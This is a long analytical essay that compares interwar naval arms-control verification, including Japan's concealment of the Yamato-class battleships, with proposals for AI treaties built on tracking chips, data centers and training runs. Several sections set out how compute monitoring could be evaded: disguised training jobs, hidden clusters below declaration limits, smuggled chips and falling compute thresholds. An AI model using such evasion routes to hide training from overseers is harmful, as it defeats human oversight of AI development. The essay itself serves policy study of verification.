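A British government statement in August 1939 may refer to this purchase. According to the Auckland Star's *British Purchases?* (1939), the Ministry of Supply denied any knowledge of orders from Škoda but acknowledged "small armament contracts" with two private Czech firms about 18 months earlier. The firms had nearly completed the deliveries, making some of them after the German occupation. The timing fits the armor order, but 12,500 tons was not a small order, and the Admiralty did its own buying. The statement only weakly supports the claim that Germany let the armor through.

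The shortage of British armor capacity behind the Czech purchase was temporary. The Admiralty paid for new plant in 1936 and again in 1938, and by mid-1938 British works had enough to make about 62,000 tons a year in wartime, slightly more than in 1918. Late gun mountings also delayed the ships that needed armor, which gave the plate makers time to catch up. Lost capacity slowed British rearmament by a few years, and mountings remained a problem for longer than armor did.

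In principle, this kind of decline could make a treaty more stable. If every member's armor works are idle, a member that decides to break the limits needs years to build a larger fleet, and the others have time to respond. But the decline can be unequal, because a government that means to keep the limits has little reason to pay for idle plants, while one that expects to leave can prepare. When Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, the shortage of British gun mountings limited Britain's response and did nothing to restrain Japan.

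Maurer and Maurer argue that Japan attacked in 1941 partly because it had a head start in warship construction that American building would soon erase. A Japanese government document from September 1941, quoted by Costlow, supports this argument with a prediction that American naval strength would surpass Japan's after the following autumn. But the head start was not mainly in battleships. In 1937, Britain laid down five battleships and the United States one before Japan laid down Yamato in November.

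It is also uncertain how much of the American delay the treaty caused. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation at the next successful naval conference, in London in 1930, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion for the lack of new ships. In 1936 the United States did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942. Stimson was defending his own treaty, but the gap between what the United States could build and what it did build is good evidence for his view. Costlow counters that Congress held back partly because it expected further treaties to require it to scrap whatever it paid for. Domestic politics and the treaties probably both contributed to the delay. Whatever the cause, the countries that had observed the limits most carefully had the most rebuilding to do.

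### Why the same industry produced no treaty before 1914

The main objection to giving concentration much credit is that the industry was about as concentrated before the First World War, when Britain and Germany failed to agree on naval limits. Each country relied on a handful of armor and gun makers. This was already a political issue in 1901, when a committee of the German parliament complained that the armor monopoly of Krupp and the industrialist Stumm was costing the navy three million marks a year. The committee wanted the government to build its own armor works, according to the New Zealand Times' *Naval Armour Plates* (1901).

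An agreement would also have needed only Britain and Germany to sign. The two countries discussed limits several times between 1908 and 1912. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral in a European war before it would seriously cut its program. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and the talks failed. Churchill then proposed in 1912 and 1913 that both countries stop building battleships for a year, but Germany was not interested.

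Britain's ability to outbuild Germany helped persuade Germany to accept second place, but not to sign a treaty. In 1913 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy minister, publicly accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. That would have given Germany 62.5 percent of British strength, close to the share that Japan accepted nine years later. But both countries kept building.

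Comparing the Anglo-German talks with other attempts at naval limits makes the link with concentration look weaker still.

| Attempt | Makers of armor and heavy guns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Chile, 1902 | None in either country | Agreement |
| Britain and Germany, 1908–13 | A few firms in each country | No agreement |
| The five Washington powers, 1921–22 | A few makers in each country | Agreement |
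| The same powers, 1935–36 | Fewer in Britain than in 1922 | Japan left and the limits lapsed |

A naval agreement could succeed when there was no armor industry and could fail when the industry was highly concentrated. Four cases are too few to prove much, and they differ in many other ways, but they make it hard to argue that concentration was either necessary or sufficient for an agreement.

Historians usually attribute the different result in 1922 to the war's effects. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* starts from the view that the war had destroyed the old international system and governments needed new rules for dealing with one another. Many people in the early 1920s also feared another naval race, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The U.S. Naval Institute article adds that the war had damaged the battleship's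 reputation. Submarines had done more harm to Britain than the German battle fleet had, and the American airman Billy Mitchell was insisting that bombs could sink any battleship.

The same article gives most weight to domestic politics. Harding needed to take the issue back from Borah, and all three main governments wanted to cut spending. Diplomats ran the talks and used admirals as technical advisers. In 1912, by contrast, Tirpitz had the Kaiser's support and could block any deal that reduced his program.

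Even if these changes explain why governments wanted limits, the small number of builders could still explain why they were able to agree on them so quickly. The failure to agree before 1914 does not rule this out, because Germany did not want the limits on offer. A fairer test would compare an easy-to-build weapon with a hard-to-build one at a time when the same governments wanted to limit both.

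Cruisers come closest to providing that test. Many more yards could build them than could build battleships, and they did not need the thickest armor or the largest guns. The Washington Treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the total number, and the members soon began competing in this class. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva but failed to agree on cruiser limits. The conference broke down because the British wanted to keep a large number of cruisers and could not agree with the Americans on their size and guns. Failure is the result one would expect if concentration mattered, but the number of yards does not seem to have been an obstacle. In 1930, with new leaders in office and the Depression straining their budgets, the same three governments agreed to limit cruisers, though cruisers were no harder to build than in 1927.

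## What could be seen: shipyards, the Yamato class and AI hardware

The Washington Treaty did not provide for inspectors in its members' shipyards. Each member had to tell the others when it authorized a replacement capital ship, when it laid the keel, how large the ship would be and when it was complete. The others checked these reports as well as they could through newspapers, published budgets and the naval attachés at their embassies. These checks made it very difficult to build a battleship in secret, because construction took two to four years and each country had only a few docks and slipways long enough, so foreign governments knew where to look. They found it much harder to learn a ship's exact tonnage, the caliber of its guns or the thickness of its armor.

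### What foreigners could learn in Japan

In the 1920s the United States learned a good deal about the Japanese navy by asking. Pyke (2016), in *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a master's thesis based on American intelligence files, describes letters in which the US attaché in Tokyo asked the Japanese Navy Ministry detailed questions about naval aviation and got full answers. Shipyard visits were often just as open. In 1929, at Sasebo, a yard that specialized in smaller warships, the attaché got close enough to the new heavy cruiser Haguro to correct American drawings of its class. The next year a Japanese officer volunteered the pitch of a new destroyer's propellers. The navy's published budgets were also almost always truthful.

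This openness ended around the time Japan left the treaties. After a visit in February 1931, the Americans did not inspect Sasebo again for about five years. In 1936 they had to protest before the commander let them into some of the workshops, and in 1937 he kept them away from the slipways and the dry dock. But the Americans could still gather some information without Japanese permission. In 1936 their radio operators listened in on the rebuilt battleship Nagato's speed trials and learned that it could make 25 knots, not the 23.5 the US Navy had assumed. The navy responded by requiring its next battleships to reach 27 knots.

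### Ships that foreigners saw and misjudged

The four Mogami-class cruisers show how little observers could learn from seeing a ship. Japan announced them under the London Naval Treaty of 1930 as light cruisers of 8,500 tons with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The navy had secretly told its designers to make the guns easy to replace with 8-inch ones if Japan left the treaties. Mogami came out at 11,169 tons, including some fuel that the treaty's measure excluded. Even without that fuel, the ship was heavier than Japan had declared. This was closer to cheating than anything Japan did with its later battleships.

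In April 1940 the US attaché reported, correctly, that the Mogami-class cruisers now carried ten 8-inch guns and that their designers had planned the change from the beginning. Two of the ships had been in plain view with their new guns, but the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it did not believe the hulls could bear the weight. The Americans knew that Mogami's welded hull had buckled badly on its trials in 1935, but they underestimated how thoroughly Japan had rebuilt the ships. They accepted that the cruisers had 8-inch guns only after photographing the wreck of one, Mikuma, at the Battle of Midway in 1942.

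Foreign intelligence also credited Japan with ships it had never designed. Several supposedly reliable reports described Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns, and one British report included a sketch. According to Pyke, the United States ordered six Alaska-class large cruisers in response, and Japan then planned six large cruisers to match them. Poor visibility can thus make a rival look stronger or weaker than it is, and either error can lead to more building.

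### How Japan hid Yamato and Musashi

Japan was under no treaty limit when it started building the Yamato class. It had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and the limits ended two years later. The navy approved the final design in July 1936, while the limits were still in force, but they restricted construction, not design. Workers laid Yamato's keel in a dry dock at Kure on 4 November 1937 (Weapons and Warfare, *Yamato 1941 Part I*, 2020), and Mitsubishi's yard at Nagasaki started Musashi in 1938. The two ships are evidence of how much a navy could conceal in peacetime, but they are not evidence that Japan broke the treaty.

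The navy hid part of the cost by putting fictitious destroyers in its budget, which mattered because American analysts had come to depend on Japanese budgets. It also called the ships' 46-centimeter (18.1-inch) guns "40-centimeter" (about 16 inches) in official papers, so even a stolen document could mislead. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its diameter, so an 18.1-inch shell weighs about 45 percent more than a 16-inch shell of the same shape.

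At Kure the navy put up large fences, posted guards and covered the harbor-side windows of passing trains. Nagasaki was harder to screen because the yard lay in full view of the city. Mitsubishi hung large curtains around the slipway, and a two-story warehouse was built to block the view from the American consulate. The yard swore its workmen to secrecy and kept a sick man's job open instead of bringing in a replacement. Foreign naval officers could not visit either yard. The first Westerner to see one of the ships up close was the naval attaché of Germany, Japan's ally, in October 1942.

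Concentrating an industry in a few sites makes it easier to watch only if its owner cannot close them off. Very few Japanese yards could build a 64,000-ton ship, so foreigners could tell where to look, but the navy had only a couple of sites to screen.

The screens did not hide the fact that Japan was building something very large. In January 1939 the British assistant attaché saw welding lights through the screens at Nagasaki and judged from them that the hull was more than 720 feet long. He also noticed that Mitsubishi had recently enlarged and strengthened the slipway. Musashi was actually 839 feet long. That error of 14 percent matters more than it seems, because for ships of the same proportions

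tonnage₁ / tonnage₂ = (length₁ / length₂)³.

A ship with Musashi's proportions but only 720 feet long would displace about 40,000 tons, 37 percent less than Musashi. The attaché meant 720 feet as a minimum, and nobody seems to have done exactly this calculation, but it shows how an observer could estimate a ship's length fairly well and still badly underestimate its displacement.

### What the estimates said

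Some of the earliest estimates were among the most accurate. In December 1936 the American ambassador reported that the attachés in Tokyo thought battleships of 50,000 tons were possible (Grew 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). His British colleague told him in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. Later estimates were less accurate, as the table shows. Most of the table's later entries come from a NavWeaps chronology, which draws mainly on the historian John Prados.

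| Date | Who made the estimate | Tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1936 | Attachés in Tokyo | Up to 50,000 | 16-inch or larger |
| January 1938 | British, French and German attachés | 45,000 | Probably twelve 16-inch |
| October 1939 | US attaché | 40,000 to 43,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
| November 1941 | US attaché | 40,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| October 1942 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
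| Spring 1943 | US Pacific Fleet intelligence | Not given | Nine 17.7-inch |
| February 1944 | US photo interpreters and ship designers | At least 60,000 | Nine 18-inch |
| December 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence | 45,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| Actual | | About 64,000 | Nine 18.1-inch |

The number of ships was uncertain too. In October 1939 the US attaché reported eight new capital ships under construction, when Japan had started only two of the Yamato class. Admiral Leahy had told Congress in May that Japan was believed to be building three, of 42,000 or 46,000 tons, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Arms Race* (1939). But the attaché's report of November 1941, summarized in Warshipsresearch's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024), was only about a month early in saying that the first ship had recently entered service.

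Observers often relied on assumptions about what Japan could make. The Soviet attaché correctly identified where Japan was developing its 18-inch gun, but he concluded that Japan could not machine guns of that size without importing the equipment. His mistake shows the risk of estimating a rival's weapons from its industrial bottlenecks. An American author argued that no turret could hold several 18-inch guns, and that Japan would choose 16-inch guns because the United States had chosen them.

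Captured papers, prisoners and aircraft eventually supplied better evidence, but the Americans were slow to believe it. In February 1944 two bombers photographed the Japanese base at Truk, and one picture showed a Yamato-class ship. Specialists in Pearl Harbor concluded that it carried 18-inch guns. Ship designers agreed that it must displace at least 60,000 tons, but argued that such a ship would be impractical. In June a prisoner who had been Admiral Yamamoto's clerk repeated the Japanese navy's jokes about its "special type" 40-centimeter guns. This convinced Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's chief intelligence officer, but the Office of Naval Intelligence still listed 16-inch guns in December.

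American staff officers were working with the correct caliber for the Yamato class's guns by April 1945, so Weapons and Warfare is wrong to say that the US Navy learned their size only after the war. The quality of the armor, however, remained unknown until the U.S. Naval Proving Ground tested a turret plate in October 1946.

The historian Malcolm Muir argues that this ignorance led the United States to build battleships against the wrong standard, such as the old treaty limits. Pyke accepts part of this but points out that American designers cared more about speed, because the new ships had to keep up with aircraft carriers. Aircraft sank both Yamato and Musashi, so the mistake did the Americans little harm, but it could have done much more if battleships had decided the war.

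### Japan's refusal in 1938

Japan's silence about Yamato's size helped undo the remaining limits on battleships long before that size became known. In 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a new London treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit and would have cut the largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14 if Japan had agreed. Japan refused at the end of March 1937, so the gun limit stayed at 16 inches. By June, according to the Evening Post's *Naval Intentions* (1937), Britain and Japan were exchanging no naval information.

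On 5 February 1938 the three governments sent notes to Tokyo. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of Japanese ships above the limits (Hansard). The three governments would take back their freedom to build larger ships unless Japan explicitly assured them that the reports were unfounded.

Japan declined on 12 February, when Yamato had already been under construction for three months. Japan objected in its reply, summarized in Press Association's *Details Refused*, that it had not signed the treaty and that its silence proved nothing about the size of its ships. It offered to discuss limits on total numbers, which mattered more to a country with a smaller fleet than limits on the size of each ship. An accompanying statement added that Japan could not risk disclosing its plans because its armaments were small compared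 with those of Britain and America. This last argument was partly sincere, since a weaker navy relying on a few exceptional ships to make up for its smaller numbers would lose much of the advantage if its rivals matched them in time.

The American government then had to decide whether it knew enough to use a treaty article that let members exceed the limits if an outsider had authorized or built an oversized ship. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, doubted that anyone could certify that Japan had done so. He preferred another article, which covered changes in national security. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Secretary of State Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese violation of the limits but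 thought that Japan's refusal to give information was itself a threat to American security. He eventually agreed to use the first article, with a draft explanation that Japan's refusal left the members no choice but to accept the reports.

The US Navy wanted no upper limit. Britain and France feared having no limit would encourage other European navies. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British pressed for any reasonable limit, even a high one, at a meeting in April. On 30 June the three governments raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons (Hansard). Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. The following year a bill in Congress provided for two American ships of 45,000 tons.

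Meanwhile, Japanese naval circles were saying that larger foreign ships would force Japan to build larger ones too, according to the Press Association's *Navy Strength*. Yamato's planned displacement was already about 40 percent above even the new limit.

Japanese secrecy was only part of the reason for the higher limit. The US Navy already wanted more freedom, and Japan's refusal gave it a good reason to ask. A battleship took three or four years to build, so a government that waited to measure Yamato before ordering one in reply would have started far too late. Under these conditions, a refusal to answer can affect a treaty nearly as much as a confirmed violation.

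### The alleged EUV machine in China

In June 2026 ASML flatly denied that one of its EUV machines, which are the size of a school bus, was in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told company executives that Washington believed one could be operating there. ASML said it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. It also said the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so it would be hard to move or run one without ASML noticing.

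The Commerce Department did not say whether it had proof. Anonymous officials said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, but they would not share the evidence because it was sensitive. ASML has an interest in denying the story, but its argument is stronger on the public evidence, because it makes only a few dozen EUV machines a year and should be able to account for each one. The officials may also have been referring to something else, such as the Chinese prototype in Shenzhen, which contains parts from older ASML machines, but this is a guess.

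Satellites could not have settled the dispute, because lithography machines stand inside buildings. The Shenzhen prototype had existed for most of a year before Reuters described it. Outsiders know where ASML's EUV machines are mainly because one company sells and services all of them. This is the best example of concentration making an industry easier to observe, and it had no close naval equivalent, because every great power had its own builders. The advantage applies only to ASML's machines and would disappear if Chinese companies began making their own in quantity.

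Fabs are easier to find than the machines inside them because a new fab covers a large site, takes years to build and uses a great deal of electricity. An aerial picture does not show how small the features on a fab's chips are or what share of the chips work, and that share usually stays secret. Analysts can measure the features by buying a product and cutting open the chip, as they did with SMIC's phone processors, whereas nobody could buy a sample of Yamato's armor.

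### Data centers, chips and training runs

Like a shipyard, a large data center takes a long time to build and cannot move. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as already usable for rough detection and notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared site by its heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centers partly from building permits and satellite pictures, in which analysts can count the cooling units. These methods work best where permits are public and companies advertise their projects. Epoch AI's broader list of AI computers covered only a small part of the world's total, so a site may well exist even if it is missing from such a list.

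Analysts can convert power into a rough number of chips:

number of chips ≈ power of the site / power per chip, including cooling.

An H100 uses about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so a 140-megawatt site could run about 100,000 of them. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the same site filled with Huawei's less efficient systems would have only a little over 40 percent as much computing power as it would with Nvidia's. Outsiders can therefore measure a site's electricity use quite well and still be far off about its computing power, just as they could measure the length of Musashi's hull and still be far off about the ship.

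The chips themselves are much harder to follow. A person can carry an H100 by hand, and a chip can pass through several owners between leaving a warehouse and being installed. Ansari points out that export controls alone do not detect resale or show what a buyer does with a chip. The makers' sales records give a good count of new chips, but the wide range of the smuggling estimates shows that much less is known about chips after their first sale.

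It is even harder to see what the chips are doing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, observes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. From outside, all of these uses look the same, because an observer sees only a building that uses electricity. A battleship's purpose was obvious, and a treaty could limit the ship regardless of what its owner meant to do with it.

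Small training runs barely show up in power use. BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or about as much as 120 American homes. The 140-megawatt site would draw more than 900 times as much, so a run that used the whole site would be hard to hide, at least as industrial activity. But climate simulation and other scientific computing can also draw a lot of power steadily. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

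Information from inside the data center makes AI training easier to detect. Software that uses data on power, network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. Even that accuracy leaves many false alarms if training is rare. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so 72 percent of its alarms will be false. An operator who disguised training would make the results worse.

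Besides showing whether a run broke a limit, closer monitoring could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power or how a company organizes its research. Daley expects governments to restrict access for this reason, and Japan made a similar complaint in 1938. Several proposals for AI agreements would nevertheless put inspectors or monitoring devices inside data centers.

Rivals may also have less time to respond to an AI project than to a battleship. Japan took 49 months to build Yamato, long enough for its rivals to order ships of their own even on poor information. A training run may last only weeks or months, and its owner can copy the finished model almost at once. If other governments find out afterward, as Daley notes, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

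### What outsiders can learn

The table assumes that the owner doesn't cooperate. "Usually" and "roughly" are judgments based on the cases above.

| Item | Whether it exists | How capable it is | What it is used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | Usually, from yards, budgets and the press | Roughly; caliber and armor can stay secret for years | Obvious |
| ASML's EUV machines | Yes, from ASML's sales and service records | Well, from published specifications | Partly, from the fab's products |
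| Chinese lithography machines | Hard to learn while they are in a laboratory | Poorly, until fabs sell chips made with them | Partly, from the fab's products |
| Fab | Yes, from construction and power use | Partly, by examining its chips; yield stays secret | Partly, from its products and customers |
| AI chips | First sales are known, later owners often are not | Well, from specifications and tests | Not visible |
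| Large data center | Usually, from images, heat and power use | Roughly, if the type of chip is known | Not visible |
| Training run | Only the largest, and only by inference | Unknown until someone tests the model | Not visible |

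## Proposals to rest an AI agreement on chip concentration

Several proposals for an AI agreement would track chips from the factory to the data center and let inspectors inside, where they could learn much of what satellites and power meters miss. These proposals rely much more on the small number of chip suppliers than the Washington Treaty relied on the small number of armor and gun makers.

### The MIRI draft

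The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with current methods. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI development before it reaches superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft agreement caps the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run.

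| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to retrain a model older than the agreement | Banned |

Governments would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so a banned run on an undeclared cluster would be very slow. Each government would also file a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

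At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The coalition would also track new chips and high-bandwidth memory from the fab to the data center, and a plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. It would normally approve chip sales between members. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between other members, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor equipment. The coalition could cap yearly chip production so that no member could build up a large reserve and then leave.

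Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text, describes last resorts that include sabotaging computer networks, seizing chips and attacking data centers. Members could use these measures against countries that never signed. The Washington Treaty had no comparable measures, but nobody thought that one hidden battleship could cause human extinction.

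Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty as a precedent for declaring inventories and for setting limits below what members already own. Their precedents for restricting suppliers are CoCom and the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign anything like their draft.

### Plan A and a lighter alternative

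The AI Futures Project published its own proposal, Plan A, in July 2026, a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, states that the two governments would track 98.5 percent of chips through audited sites, that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and that the plan assumes about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible. Plan A would make advances in AI algorithms public, whereas MIRI would ban much AI research.

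Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, ask much less of governments. AI companies would log the purpose of every job on their chips and the hours it used, and auditors would check the logs. Each company would then publish how it divides its computing power. In one example, a company cuts the share it uses to make its models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. With staff and total computing power unchanged, that cut would slow progress by about 42 percent in the simple model of research that Tadepalli uses, since (20/66)^0.45 is roughly 0.58.

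Dean and Larsen think that basic logs would be too easy to falsify, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That seems accurate enough to detect a cut as large as the one in the example. The scheme would not require the companies to move any chips or any government to sign a treaty, but it would reveal nothing about a company or government that did not share its logs.

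MIRI's draft and Plan A both need more than honest companies. Their common argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous AI needs a large number of advanced chips.
2. Only a few producers can make those chips, or the machines that make them.
3. Governments can direct those producers.
4. Rival states would accept monitoring that works through them.

### How many chips dangerous AI needs

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent improvement in models' capabilities. This is a problem for any agreement based on counting chips. Under the assumptions in MIRI's draft, an H100 sustains about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 11,700 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is roughly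 0.06 percent of the AI computing power that companies had sold by the end of 2025. If governments tracked 98.5 percent of that stock, the chips they missed would have the computing power of 300,000 H100s, enough for about 25 such runs at once. Someone would still have to collect and connect these chips without being noticed.

The number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability also falls every year. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the computing needed drops by a factor of three a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the factor at about six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025. That estimate measures the fall in computing needed to match an ability that another model already has, which is probably the more relevant figure for a secret project trying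 to catch up.

At a steady rate, the time before a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁴, the most that MIRI's draft allows, is

years = ln(100) / ln(yearly factor).

| Yearly factor | Estimate from | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 6 | Epoch AI | 2.6 |
| 16 | MIRI, low end | 1.7 |
| 60 | MIRI, high end | 1.1 |

The limits would therefore have to keep falling. At a factor of six a year, the 16-H100 limit on undeclared clusters would have to drop to less than half a chip after two years to give the same protection. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by banning research into better algorithms. Such a ban might work, but the concentration of chip supply would do little to help enforce it, because inspectors would have to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can do the research.

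Plan A is more vulnerable to this problem because it would publish new algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) points out that publication was supposed to be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the algorithms, and asks whether smaller, unmonitored clusters are already enough. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

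Anthropic wants regulation to use a lower threshold. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors. That threshold is still ten times the limit in MIRI's draft.

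The best reply is that the final training run uses only a small part of the computing power a leading developer needs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $56 million. Much of the difference goes to serving customers, but a lot also goes to experiments. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent research speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for growth in research computing, and argues that this favors limits on that computing.

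This reply works better against a developer trying to discover new methods than against one copying methods that others have found. Copying has limits too, because some methods help little outside large runs. Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. A hidden cluster would gain little from such a method even if the method were public.

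Some people also worry that a government could train a dangerous model on ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that China might be able to enlist 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers, but not in secret. The share needed would presumably shrink as algorithms improved, so this argument may not hold indefinitely.

Large numbers of chips still seem necessary for leading AI research in 2026. They are less clearly needed to reproduce a leading model a year or two later, which an agreement meant to last decades would also have to prevent.

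### How long governments could rely on the suppliers

Even if AI keeps needing many chips, new suppliers could appear. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. It cites smuggling through third countries and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a competitive model cheaply by using better memory management and synthetic data. It recommends controlling several things at once, including the size of training runs, the use of finished models and cloud access, because evading all of these controls would be harder than evading one.

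In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite estimates that the chip chokepoints have a "half-life" of five to ten years. They say that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this figure, so the figure needs more checking than usual. But it is broadly consistent with the AI Futures Project's forecast that China will have commercial-scale immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s. Plan A would have to keep working after that, until 2040.

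An agreement could keep the number of suppliers small for longer. The earlier version of MIRI's draft restricts research into making better AI chips, and both versions restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. China would then have to stop trying to catch up in an industry it has spent heavily to build. Japan gave up less under the Washington Treaty, which required it to accept a smaller fleet but let it go on making its own armor and guns.

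China would get some power over the West in return. Equipment sales would need both American and Chinese consent, so China could stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to Intel. That would probably be as hard for the US government to accept as the limits on Chinese toolmakers would be for China.

Governments may also struggle to direct the existing suppliers. Dodge and Hochberg note that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with Nvidia chips were going. They also cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents, which found that at least eleven organizations had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Chatham House says that frequent changes in American policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

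These leaks happened after the chips left the manufacturer, and production is much easier to watch than resale. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors there could record each chip before it was sold. China's government has little reason to stop smuggling into the country now, but under an agreement it would have promised to do so.

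That would not help with chips already sold. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could fairly easily find a data center with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

Chips could also report roughly where they are. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers from the server. That would be enough to show that a chip in Malaysia had not moved to mainland China. The method gives little information about a chip in a crate or a warehouse.

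### Whether China would accept monitoring

Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification against a hostile government is "almost impossible". They expect American companies to obey an agreement because US courts would enforce it, and Chinese companies to ignore it because the Communist Party would protect them. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements during the Cold War. They add that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, so there is no separate class of AI weapons to count. They would use the chokepoints to deny China as much as possible for as long as possible.

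Part of this objection does not apply to MIRI's draft, which would limit how much training anyone does rather than sorting models into civilian and military ones. Inspectors have done similar work before. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed 13 years of inspections at some missile facilities under a 1987 treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and has put more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material. AI may be harder to monitor, though, because one person can carry a chip and a training run can finish in weeks.

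Dodge and Hochberg also rely on governments to track chips well enough to keep them from China. If governments can do that, they can count many of the chips that leave Western factories. To count chips made in China, however, inspectors would need China's permission to enter the plants. The objection is therefore strongest for Chinese production, which export controls encourage.

China might accept inspectors if its leaders feared superintelligence, or feared that the United States would build it first. This is consistent with the article's claim that China would join only for an advantage, since stopping a stronger rival would be one. IFP, an American think tank, recommends the smaller step of using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures before either country has agreed to any limits.

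### Denying chips now and monitoring them later

Refusing to sell chips to a rival can make that rival harder to monitor. Suppose China wants a million AI chips a year and can make 100,000 itself. If foreign companies sell it the other 900,000, their records cover 90 percent of its new chips. If they refuse and China responds by making 600,000 a year, it gets 40 percent fewer chips than it wanted, but foreign sales records cover none of the chips it gets. An agreement that relies on foreign suppliers would then lose most of its value.

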